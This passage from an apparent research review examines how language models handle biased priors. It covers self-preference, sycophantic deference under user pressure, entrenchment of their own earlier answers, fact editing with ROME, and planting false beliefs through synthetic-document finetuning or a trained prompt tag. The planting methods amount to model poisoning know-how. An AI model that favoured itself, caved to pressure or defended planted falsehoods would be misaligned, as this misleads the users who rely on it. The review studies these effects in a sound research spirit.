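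The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. The researchers suggest that heavily reported events, such as elections, are harder to suppress. If so, the instruction works worst on the events repeated most in the training text, though the topics differ in other ways too.

The later events might have been harder to predict. To check, the researchers compared two models on questions from the last three months of 2024, a period within DeepSeek-V3.2's training data but after the end of GPT-5.1's. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on events that were new to both.

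Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of the written reasoning did not refer to anything after the cutoff, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) got better results by having a model recall relevant knowledge before answering. The gains were largest on questions where the forbidden knowledge was only indirectly related, perhaps because a model must identify knowledge as relevant before it can exclude it.

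### Self-preference and kindness

Two further experiments measure how much of a bias remains after a general request for fairness. Neither bias clearly comes from word frequencies in the pretraining text, so the experiments test the power of instructions more than whether a model doubts its prior.

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot. Each candidate or product was linked to one AI model, for instance because the candidate had praised it. The models favored the option linked to themselves 65.6% of the time. When the researchers repeated half the experiments with an instruction to be "neutral and unbiased", the figure was 64.9%. The preference generally followed whatever identity the researchers assigned. When they told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it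 favored Gemini, which praise for ChatGPT in the training text can't explain.

*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Yuanzi Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models answer survey questions in the role of real respondents. The models tended to give kinder and more socially approved answers than those people had given. This tendency was stronger after instruction tuning in four of five Qwen2.5 model sizes, so it seems to come mainly from post-training.

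After each answer, the researchers asked whether it reflected the person's background or the model's own preference, and invited a revision. The three models they tested took back some of their most benevolent answers but still leaned that way overall. The researchers see this as evidence that models have some sense of their own bias. The result is suggestive because the question never mentioned kindness. However, an answer at the kind end of a scale can only become less kind, so even random revisions would reduce the bias.

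A calculation outside the model did better. The researchers asked each question again without describing a person, to find the model's default answer, and then divided that default out:

corrected P(answer) ∝ P(answer | person) / P(answer | no person)^α

Suppose a model gives the kinder of two answers a probability of 80% by default and 60% when playing a certain person. The corrected probability is 43% with α = 0.5 and 27% with α = 1. In the experiments, an α of about 0.5 brought the model's answers close to the human ones, while an α of 1 sometimes overshot. The formula doesn't determine which α is right, and the researchers could judge that only by comparing the results with the human answers.

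### When nobody points out the bias

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers had found the bias before they wrote the instruction. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, chose tasks on which they knew common answers would mislead Llama 3. Their instruction would be bad advice for a question about the capital of France, because the common answer is correct.

Alzahrani and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model can judge when to distrust its expectations. They told the models that some images were altered, but not which ones, and gave the same warning with normal images. Accuracy on the normal images hardly changed, so the models did not start doubting every normal image. But the models still gave the usual number for about a third of the altered images.

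Christian and Mazor measured how often two models, Qwen and GPT-4.1, consulted a blinded copy when given no instruction about bias. Both models had a tool for doing so, and the scenarios stated the person's race and gender. Qwen never used the tool, and GPT-4.1 used it 3% of the time.

A fairer test of recognition would mix questions where the common answer is right with questions where it is wrong, and tell the model only that some of its expectations may be unreliable. A model that distrusted all its expectations would then lose as much accuracy on the first kind as it gained on the second. Zhang and colleagues' counting task could be adapted by including many rows of exactly 20 or 30 letters, where the model's tendency to answer in multiples of ten gives the right number.

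## Conversation experiments: deference to the model's own earlier text

In a conversation, a model predicts each answer from text that includes its earlier answers. If its first answer came from a biased prior, the model may repeat it both because the prior is still in its weights and because the answer is now in its prompt.

### Why earlier text acts as a second prior

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text that agrees with what came before, because documents are usually coherent. For example, a writer who calls a bridge unsafe in one paragraph seldom calls it safe in the next. When the model generates text, it also favors continuations that agree with its own earlier sentences. During training, the earlier text came from real documents, but in use it comes from the model, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

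A model that defers to its own earlier text can count the same expectation twice. Suppose it gives a popular claim a probability of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, and writes the claim down. The written sentence adds no new evidence. But if the model treats it as a statement from an independent source that is right 75% of the time, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%. After another such sentence, they rise to 27 to 1, or 96%. This is the same mistake as treating ninety copies of a text as ninety independent sources, except that here the model wrote the copies.

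The Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025) describes an experiment in which positive text about Vladimir Putin made a GPT model more positive about him later on. Lehr, one of the researchers who tested models for self-preference, accepts that next-token prediction would explain this shift. He doubts that it explains why the effect was much larger when the model had a sense of choice. Next-token prediction might explain that too, since people who freely choose to praise someone usually mean it, and a model could learn this from text.

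Deference to a user is separate from deference to the model's own earlier text, and often works against it. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models in conversations where the user kept pushing an answer. Plain repetition led models to adopt the answer 15.0% of the time, and emotional appeals or fallacious arguments were no more effective. Of the 2,453 adoptions that lasted to the final turn, 84.0% began after the first push and only 6.6% after the third. Each refusal may have made the next one more likely. The pattern could also arise if models give way at once on questions where they are unsure, leaving only their firmer answers for the later pushes.

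Telling models to resist pressure is an imperfect remedy. *BeliefScope* (2026), which measures responses to evidence and to pressure separately, found that models given such instructions sometimes moved away from the requested answer instead of keeping their original position.

### Hiding a model's first answer

Researchers can delete a model's earlier answer from a conversation, whereas they can't make a person forget one on demand. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* to isolate the effect of a model's own text. They asked a model questions such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. They then told it that another, fictitious language model, with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer or the opposite one. In a third condition, they replaced the advice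 with "xx". The model then answered again, with its first answer visible in half of the conditions and replaced by "xx" in the rest.

On average, the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Without advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer, but the averages imply that it changed about one in eight hidden ones. Some of those changes were due to chance, because Gemma's answers were partly random.

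Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about latitudes. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias, a tendency to rate an option more highly because one has chosen it. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* tested 19 models on tasks adapted from studies of people and also found signs of this bias.

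Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations, one of which was that Gemma copied its first answer without rereading the question. They asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the substituted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own answers, so it was still reading the question.

The effect was about as large when the questions were about invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt. This is evidence against another possible explanation of the effect, that anything in the prompt outweighs knowledge in the weights.

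Finally, they told Gemma that the first answer came from a different language model. The effect vanished: Gemma changed 33.2% of the answers when they were shown and 31.3% when they were hidden. Kumaran and colleagues infer a drive toward self-consistency. The result rules out a simple tendency to favor whatever answer is in the prompt. However, a good predictor of text would behave the same way, since people agree with their own earlier statements more than with other people's. The researchers also stated in the new prompt that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which they had not said about Gemma's own answers.

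### How a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

The same experiment shows that models overreact to criticism. If a model gives its answer a probability p, and an adviser who is right with probability a disagrees, Bayes' rule gives

new confidence = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a].

If p is 80% and a is 70%, the model's confidence should fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer. On questions with two possible answers, like these, it should switch only if its initial confidence was lower than the adviser's accuracy. The table compares this rule with Gemma's behavior when it couldn't see its first answer.

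| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if confidence was below | Usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the most striking, because an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin flip. On average, Gemma's confidence moved 2.6 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as far after supporting advice. For GPT-4o, the figures were 2.4 and 1.1.

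These two biases can coexist because they come from different parts of the prompt. The model's own answer raises its confidence too much, and criticism lowers it too much. In the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, confidence was on average 14 points too high when the model's answer was visible and there was no advice. It was 34 points too low when the answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed. With a visible answer and opposing advice, the average error was under 1 point, so testing only that condition might have suggested that the model weighed evidence almost perfectly.

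The biases don't always cancel out. When GPT-4o could see its answers, opposing advice still changed them 83.8% of the time, and its confidence then ended up 25 points too low.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may make models too deferential, but they note that ordinary sycophancy would also exaggerate the effect of agreement. The pattern might instead come from the text models are trained on. When a written conversation includes an objection, it is often because the first answer was wrong, so a model could learn to expect a correction whenever someone objects.

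A model's stated confidence may also reflect its commitment to an answer more than the evidence for it. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then later decide whether to give a user that answer or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. In the models that answered without extended reasoning, the probabilities behind the answers predicted both about equally well. After Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that those probabilities could explain, the remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted accuracy. High stated confidence in a popular claim may therefore mainly mean that the model will keep giving that claim as its answer.

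### One planted word and a different question

Commitment to an answer also affects other questions. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, put a Yes or a No in the model's previous turn and measured how this changed its answer to a related question. For example, the model might appear to have answered whether chess is a sport, and then have to say whether chess is mainly a hobby. The test covered 22 open models and 3,600 ordered pairs of questions about activities, foods, animals and social groups. Armstrong defined the effect, called coupling, as

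κ = log-odds of Yes after a planted Yes − log-odds of Yes after a planted No.

Changing that one word moved the probability of a later Yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen 3 model.

Later answers often moved away from the planted answer. In three base models, a planted Yes made a later Yes more likely for 63% to 93% of pairs, but in post-trained versions of the same models it did so for only 44% to 52%. Some reversals are reasonable, since someone who considers chess a sport may be less inclined to call it a hobby. But logic can't explain them all, because in another version of Qwen 3 the share of pairs that moved toward the planted answer rose from 12% to 81% when Armstrong told the model to answer the same questions as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent.

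Inside each model, most of the effect depends on a single direction shared across questions. Armstrong subtracted the internal activations after a planted No from those after a planted Yes, and averaged the differences over many questions. Removing this average direction left at most 17% of the coupling, while removing a random direction left at least 75%. But the direction also seems to carry a general tendency to say yes or no, so it evidently isn't specific to commitment. Even a gentler version of the removal changed 34% and 40% of the answers that two of the Qwen 3 models gave to questions asked on their own. Because the experiment compares two words in the model's own turn, it also can't show whether the same word from another speaker would have had less effect.

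### Whether one wrong fact causes the next

In longer answers, an early error can lead to more. Muru Zhang and colleagues called this snowballing. They found that models defended wrong answers with further claims, even though in those cases they had the knowledge to correct themselves and rejected the same claims when asked about them separately.

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested whether a model's early error causes its later ones. They collected 111 answers in which one of three models made a false claim about an obscure subject and then built on it. They replaced the false claim with the correct one and let the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

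A different wrong fact worked just as well as the correct one, which suggests that its being correct was not what helped the models. The wrong fact left 60.8% of the continuations without errors, compared with 54.6% for the correct fact. When Sadi and colleagues asked the questions separately, the models got only 2 of the 111 right, so they had no suppressed knowledge to return to, at least on these questions.

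Even the size of the drop should be read cautiously, because Sadi and colleagues selected original answers in which the models had built on a wrong fact. Those answers were nearly certain to contain further errors, so a fresh continuation would probably contain fewer for that reason alone. The experiment shows that earlier text affects what comes next, but not that it prevents a model from giving correct answers it could otherwise give. Testing that would require questions that each model answers correctly without the earlier text.

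### Updates that an observer can predict

All these experiments change a conversation to see how the model responds. Entrenchment, a predictable tendency for a model to move further toward what it already believes, can also appear when the model simply reasons at length. It is hard to identify in a single case because a model that becomes more confident may have found a good argument.

Bayesian reasoning provides a test that works across many cases. If b is a reasoner's belief in a claim, expressed as a probability, and Δb is the change in it after further thought or evidence, then

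E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for every p.

This is the martingale property, which means that the expected posterior equals the prior. Suppose a claim has a probability of 60%, and a reasoner is about to see the result of a test that is right 80% of the time. The result will favor the claim with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%, and raise the posterior to 86%. Otherwise the posterior will fall to 27%. The average is 0.56 × 86% + 0.44 × 27%, or 60%, the same as the prior. If the reasoner expected the test to raise its probability on average, its probability should already be higher than 60%. Falck and colleagues checked for the same property when they had models invent results for a drug trial.

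He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measurement. They fit a line through many changes of belief,

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + ε,

and call the estimate of β₁ the Martingale Score. It is positive if high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall. For example, suppose a model starts four questions at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and its beliefs change by −6, −2, +2 and +6 points. The slope is 0.04/0.20, so the score is 0.2. If the changes were +6, −6, −6 and +6 points, the score would be zero, because the starting belief would not predict the direction.

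The experiments covered GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama 4 models. The questions asked about future events, opinions from a forum where people invite counterarguments, and whether a machine learning conference would accept a paper. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions had positive scores. The scores averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. A score of 0.1 means that a belief that starts 10 points higher rises by about one point more in a single step of reasoning, and this can add up over several steps.

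Asking a model to be critical of its prior opinion made almost no difference. The average entrenchment score across all the tests was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with none. DeepSeek R1, which was trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length, was less entrenched than the others. Having two copies of a model debate also lowered entrenchment overall, and in forecasting no debate score differed significantly from zero. But for papers, the debate score was higher than the ordinary one in 13 of 18 comparisons.

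He and colleagues had GPT-4o act as an independent observer, reading the reasoning and estimating after each step how likely the claim was, so the scores may partly reflect changes in GPT-4o's own judgment as it read. Two people who rated up to 20 of the problems broadly agreed with its estimates, but that is a small check. Random errors are less of a concern because they would lower the scores. A starting estimate that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one.

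### Whether a predictable update can be rational

A model can get a positive score even when its reasoning improves its estimates. Suppose its first impressions are too cautious, so that claims it puts at 60% are true 70% of the time, and claims it puts at 40% are true 30% of the time. Good reasoning would raise the 60% to 70% and lower the 40% to 30%, giving a score of 1, far higher than any that He and colleagues found. The score is correct as a sign of a fault, because an ideal reasoner would have started at 70% and 30%, but the fault is in the first impressions.

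Accuracy helps distinguish harmful entrenchment from the repair of cautious guesses. In forecasting, combinations of model and instructions with scores near zero did slightly better than always guessing 50%, while those with scores around 0.04 did worse. That suggests entrenchment more than repair, but it is a correlation across different models and instructions, and He and colleagues could not show it for papers. Individual changes of belief moved toward the truth slightly more often than away from it, so the reasoning was not merely reinforcing first impressions.

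Predictable movement in the other direction can also be rational. A model that recognized it had overrated widely copied claims would lower its confidence in them, and anyone who knew about the bias could predict that. A score of zero doesn't prove that the prior is sound either, because a model that never changed its confidence would also score zero. This limits the score's use as a test of doubt.

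### What longer reasoning may do to a pretraining belief

None of these experiments used claims known to be overrepresented in the training text. Their questions were about the latitudes of towns, future events and whether penguins are cute, so they provide only indirect evidence about popular errors. But the same mechanism should apply. A model that starts reasoning from a popular claim puts that claim in its own context, and later steps tend to build on it. The arguments it recalls come from the same text as the claim, and people who repeat a claim usually repeat the arguments for it, so the model might repeat the prior for ten steps without examining it.

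Reasoning can still correct a prior when it adds something the first answer did not use, such as a calculation or a check of dates. This may be why reasoning helped some models much more than others in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The models tested by He and colleagues are now old, and their study did not systematically cover models trained to reason at length.

Starting again without the first answer removes only part of the problem, because it can't remove a bias in the weights. When the smaller Gemma model answered a second time without seeing its first answer or any advice, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated. But the questions were about latitude, where its confidence had been reasonable to begin with.

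## Weight experiments: editing facts and planting false ones

Researchers can also plant a false belief in a model by changing its weights. They then know exactly which text produced the belief, which nobody knows for a belief from pretraining. They can check whether the model ever treats the belief as suspect, and whether that depends on how often the text repeated the claim or who made it.

Weight experiments use two main methods. Knowledge editing changes a single stored fact by altering selected weights directly. Synthetic document finetuning trains a model further on many invented documents that treat a false claim as true.

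### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, a method for editing facts in a model's weights. In one example, the edited model places the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, in Paris.

The researchers first locate where the model recalls the fact. They run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record all its internal activations. They run it again with random noise added to the tower's name, which usually stops the model from predicting "Seattle". Then they repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one activation to its original value, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

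In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At this position, the feedforward parts of the middle layers, which process each token separately, contributed much more than attention, which moves information between tokens.

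The second step is to compute a change to one of those layers. Meng and colleagues treat a weight matrix W in the layer as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, the key, represents the subject, and multiplying it by W gives another list v, the value, which carries what the model recalls about that subject. They find the tower's key k* by averaging over 50 short random texts that end in its name. They then search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing what kind of thing it takes the Space Needle to be. The new matrix is

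Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / [(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*],

where C summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*, so the tower's entry now leads to Paris. For any other subject with key k, the output moves by a fraction of the same change:

(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*.

If this fraction is 0.02 for the Eiffel Tower, its entry receives 2% of the change. The method therefore works best when the keys for different subjects barely overlap.

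The third step is to test the edit on the original wording, on a rewording and on an unrelated fact. In a test of 10,000 facts, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the inserted answer to the original wording 99.8% of the time. This test doesn't cover what follows from the inserted fact. For example, if the edit places the Space Needle in Paris, consistent answers would also direct a tourist to France to see it.

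### Popular facts and reworded questions

*On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (Ma, Ju and colleagues, 2024) tested edited versions of Llama 2 with more realistic prompts. The table shows how often the new and old answers appeared after edits with ROME, in percent.

| Prompt | New answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 99.9 | not given |
| Close rewording | 74.7 | 2.2 |
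| Original wording, after a passage about the subject | 55.7 | 26.3 |
| Fill-in-the-blank question, after such a passage | 24.7 | 24.8 |
| User doubts the new fact | 16.9 | 40.7 |

The researchers had removed the old answer from the passages, so when the model still gave it, it came from the weights. The last row is weaker evidence because one of the two expressions of doubt suggested the old answer, so the model may have deferred to the user.

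The old answers also came back in ordinary conversation. Ma and colleagues made 50 edits with a related method and had GPT-4 play a user who chatted about neighboring topics. In 38% of the conversations, the edited model gave the new answer and later went back to the old one. One edit credited the novel *Misery* to Richard Dawkins. When the conversation turned to Dawkins's career as a biologist, the model contradicted itself about who wrote the book.

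Popular facts were the hardest to edit robustly. Ma and colleagues measured popularity by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page had and how many links the subject had in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Edits to popular facts still worked well on the original wording, but on rewordings, ROME's success was below its overall average by about 14 points for the most viewed subjects and about 21 points for the most connected ones. The unedited model also recalled popular facts somewhat better.

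A likely reason is that pretraining presents a popular fact in many different wordings, so an edit that targets one wording leaves the old answer accessible through others. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) offers a similar explanation for its finding that edited facts survive later training less well than pretrained ones. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found more directly that edits suppress old facts without erasing them. A mask learned from a small set of edits, which switches off selected weights, also recovered the original answers to other edited facts.

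When further training removes an edit, though, the old answer doesn't always return. In one case from *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), an edit changed a model's answer from "Paris" to "Philadelphia", and after further training the model answered "London". The paper notes, based on a reading of examples, that models often fell back on a more common word of the same kind. A frequency bias would produce this pattern once the memory of a particular fact is damaged, but hand-picked examples can't show how often it happens.

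Yuji Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found that popular facts are also easy to damage by accident. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, they linked 432,562 facts into a network in which two facts are neighbors if they share a person, place or thing. They finetuned four recent models on false facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, then retested the models on facts up to five links away that they had previously answered correctly. About 36% of those answers became wrong. In all four models, the share was higher for facts with popular answers, meaning answers shared by many other facts in the network. Finetuning on a false version of such a fact also generally did more damage to its neighbors, but the difference was clear in only one model.

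The two results are compatible. Ma and colleagues tried to replace a popular fact with a particular falsehood that would hold up under rewording, while Yuji Zhang and colleagues counted any wrong answer to a fact they had not targeted. Guessing may also contribute to the second result. A model that doesn't know where an obscure writer was born might correctly guess "the United States" because it is a common answer. The test would count this as knowledge, although a small change to the weights could easily alter the guess.

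### What else should change

To test an edit's consequences, researchers need to specify what those consequences should be. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that researchers usually can't do this. Suppose an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots. They might both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else, and the edit gives no reason to prefer any of these. If someone edits a model to believe that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether the model should also believe that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and lied about it.

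The right result also depends on what the model already believes and why it should accept the new claim. A person who hears that the Space Needle is in London can consider who said it and whether they were joking, but an edit supplies only the sentence. Two rational people with different background beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so a surprising answer after an edit may mean that the model revised its beliefs badly or that it reasoned sensibly from an unusual prior. The same ambiguity arises with a model that stops at 66%.

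Hase and colleagues also question whose belief an edit changes. If a model represents many kinds of writer, an edit might change what one of them would say and leave the others alone. They point out that nearly all editing tests replace true answers with false ones, although earlier work had found that inserting falsehoods is easier than correcting a model's mistakes. High success rates in such tests are therefore weak evidence of how easily anyone could correct a popular error.

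To get a defined right answer, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world. They trained a small model, with 83 million weights, on 204 million tokens of statements about people and things, in which some properties depended on others. Where someone studied, for example, affected their likely occupation. A Bayesian calculation then gave the correct belief after each edit:

p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | university) × p(university),

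where the sum runs over the possible universities.

The calculation estimates each probability by counting statements, starting from one imaginary statement for every option. Suppose there are two universities, and 10% of graduates from the first become politicians, compared with 80% from the second. If the text contains ten statements that a woman attended the first, the probability that she attended the second is 1/12, and the probability that she is a politician is about 16%. If an edit counts as 1,000 new statements that she attended the second, these probabilities rise to 1,001/1,012 and about 79%.

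After an edit, the trained model always gave the new university, but it rarely updated the facts that depended on it. When the edit should also have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model's accuracy on that question fell from 97% to 1% because it kept the old answer. One edit moved a woman to a university whose graduates were mostly politicians, but the model still called her a Hollywood producer.

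But keeping the old occupation isn't obviously irrational. The formula infers the woman's occupation only from her university and leaves out the training text's direct statements about her job. Someone who had read many times that she was a producer might well accept a correction about her education and change nothing else. The calculation also treats each repeated sentence as a new observation, so this "ideal" reasoner would count ninety copies of a sentence as ninety sources. These choices support Hase and colleagues' main argument that the right result of an edit depends on assumptions somebody has to state.

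The philosopher W. V. Quine described beliefs as a web, with general principles near the center, where changing one would disturb many others, and particular observations at the edge. Faced with a conflict, people tend to give up something near the edge. Kim and Thorne (2024), in *Epistemology of Language Models*, tested whether models do the same with 1,709 imagined observations, such as a young amphibian living on land instead of in water. When asked for the best explanation, the models usually chose a special circumstance over concluding that young amphibians do not live in water. But when asked which of two statements to revise, most gave up the general fact. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, kept the general fact in 83.1% of cases on the first task and 7.1% on the second.

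The wording may explain part of this reversal. In the second task, protecting the general fact meant choosing to revise a statement such as "there is no mistake in the observation", and a model might pick whichever statement most plainly contradicts what it has read. Still, rephrasing the question should not make a model more willing to revise a belief near the center of its web of beliefs.

Editing experiments weakly support the idea that general facts are harder to change. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) arranged facts in hierarchies and found that an editing method was nearly always more accurate on specific facts than on general ones, though often by only about 5 points.

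### Planting a belief with documents

Synthetic document finetuning avoids part of the problem of undefined consequences by describing a whole situation in which the false claim is true. Slocum and colleagues, who trained the model that believed in inverse cube gravity, began with a description several paragraphs long. For the false claim that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F, the description included reasons and supporting background. A language model then listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, generated ideas for each kind, and wrote and revised the documents. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 of these documents for each claim, about 20 million tokens in total, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

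They planted 24 false claims, mostly in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The claims varied in plausibility. Some were believable recent news, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down a move to a new league, some were subtle technical errors, and some plainly contradicted basic science. For comparison, they also tried to instill the claims with a persuasive prompt and with AlphaEdit, an editing method newer than ROME.

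Their first test of depth was whether a model used the claim in tasks that did not mention it. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Models that had learned a claim from documents or a prompt usually used it, but edited models seldom did, often picking up only one aspect of it.

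The second test measured how well the beliefs held up when challenged. The researchers told each model that it had recently learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that agreed with the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Models often abandoned beliefs that came from a prompt but kept most of those that came from documents, and some tried to convince Claude that the claim was true.

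The third test applied probes to the models' internal activations. A probe trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones classified most of the claims planted through documents as true, and the facts they had replaced as false. Planting claims by prompting worked about as well on this test. A stricter probe, trained to find any consistent difference between true statements and planted falsehoods, could pick out most of the planted claims. It could not pick out any of the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended, or three of the five dated earlier.

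The stricter probe shows that many planted beliefs leave a trace that could help a model identify them. That trace may have little to do with doubt, because the invented documents contained words of surprise more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement looked. The experiment provides no evidence that the models used this information to question the claims.

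### Which beliefs fail to take

Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were the main exception. Models given such beliefs, including the gravity model, abandoned them more easily when challenged. A model's prior therefore offers some protection against bad text. The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim predicted how well the claim could be implanted, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The original model's ratings of a claim's plausibility predicted this much less well, so the resistance depended on expectations that those ratings captured poorly.

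Longer reasoning had almost no effect on whether a model repeated planted claims. Slocum and colleagues planted six false claims in a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 and prompted it to examine the question critically, check for contradictions and consider how reliable its knowledge was. With up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, its answers switched between the false claim and the truth, in either direction, in 10% of cases or fewer. In one response about cakes, the reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but the final answer was still the planted 450°F.

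The model gave that answer because its most recent training had repeated a claim that conflicts with the popular one, though acknowledging what most people say and then rejecting it sounds like skepticism. Contradicting common opinion is therefore poor evidence that a model has considered where its beliefs came from.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training for reasoning gives models little reason to question firmly held beliefs. Their reasoning experiment used a single 2025 model, so newer ones may do better. But across several model families, larger models held the planted false claims at least as firmly as smaller ones, and planting worked best on GPT-4.1.

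Other variations tested the effect of frequency directly. Models usually came to believe a claim after training on somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For the more plausible claims, far fewer documents, repeated more often to keep the total amount of training the same, produced about the same level of belief. Repetition worked less well for the least plausible claims. Training on paraphrases of one description was enough to change a model's direct answers, but training on many kinds of documents made the model much more likely to apply the claim elsewhere. A claim that has spread through textbooks, news and forums may therefore influence a model more broadly than one that has only been copied, even if everyone who wrote about it relied on the same source.

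Slocum and colleagues rewrote the cake documents and others to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and found no effect on belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the reason is unclear. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had earlier found that models can learn during finetuning which sources to trust. The results may differ because the cake documents all agreed, so a model gained nothing by telling good sources from bad.

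### Documents labeled as false

Slocum and colleagues tested what should be the easiest clue for a model to use, a warning in the text itself. They put a note at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. Both notes reduced belief in the least plausible claims but had little or no effect on the others. A model that was shown the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy easily recognized that they were not.

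Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found the same gap with stronger warnings. Finetuning a model on documents that repeatedly labeled a claim false raised its belief in that claim from 2.5% to 88.6%, but the model interpreted the warnings correctly when they appeared in a prompt.

The training penalty suggests how this can happen. Suppose a document opens with a warning and goes on to state that cakes bake at 450°F. The model could lower its penalty for predicting "450" by learning either that documents with this warning contain that number or that cakes bake at 450°F. Both would lower the penalty equally unless other training text mentions the real temperature. A model's existing knowledge can also work against learning the false claim, which would explain why the warnings had more effect on claims that contradict basic science.

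Slocum and colleagues got a different result when they changed the format to conversations in which an instruction gave the model a false description of the world and told it to pretend the description was true. After training, the model used the false claim in these conversations but did not believe it without the instruction. They suggest that the model learned the claims as part of a role, which did not change its ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents had only part of this effect, so the conversational format seems to matter as well as the wording.

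A model that can explain why a text is unreliable may still fail to discount that text during training, as Slocum and colleagues found for most of the claims they tested. If pretraining works in a similar way, articles that debunk a myth could strengthen a model's belief in it by repeating it. This can't always happen, though, because models reject many well-known myths and presumably learned to do so from text that denies them.

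### False facts in a trained tag

Planting beliefs one at a time is slow because each needs its own documents and round of training. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They wrote about 10,000 false facts in 31 subjects and generated documents that treated each one as true. During training, every document followed a tag containing its fact. They then put new facts in the tag and asked the model questions about them.

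A model counted as believing a fact if it acted on it and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. The original 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 believed 9% of the new facts on simple questions. Training on 100 facts raised this to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%, or about ten points for each tenfold increase. Adding more documents per fact helped much less, since with 40 training facts, going from 100 documents each to 500 raised belief only from 28% to 32%. The model seems to have learned a general habit of accepting what the tag contains.

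In one of their examples, a model keeps such a fact by adjusting something else, as in Quine's web. The researchers planted in a version of Llama the false fact that Bill Gates and Paul Allen founded Microsoft in Seattle in 1978. When they then mentioned records of a Microsoft office in Albuquerque in 1975, the model replied that the office was an early operational location and not the founding site. This reply implies that Microsoft had an office three years before it was founded.

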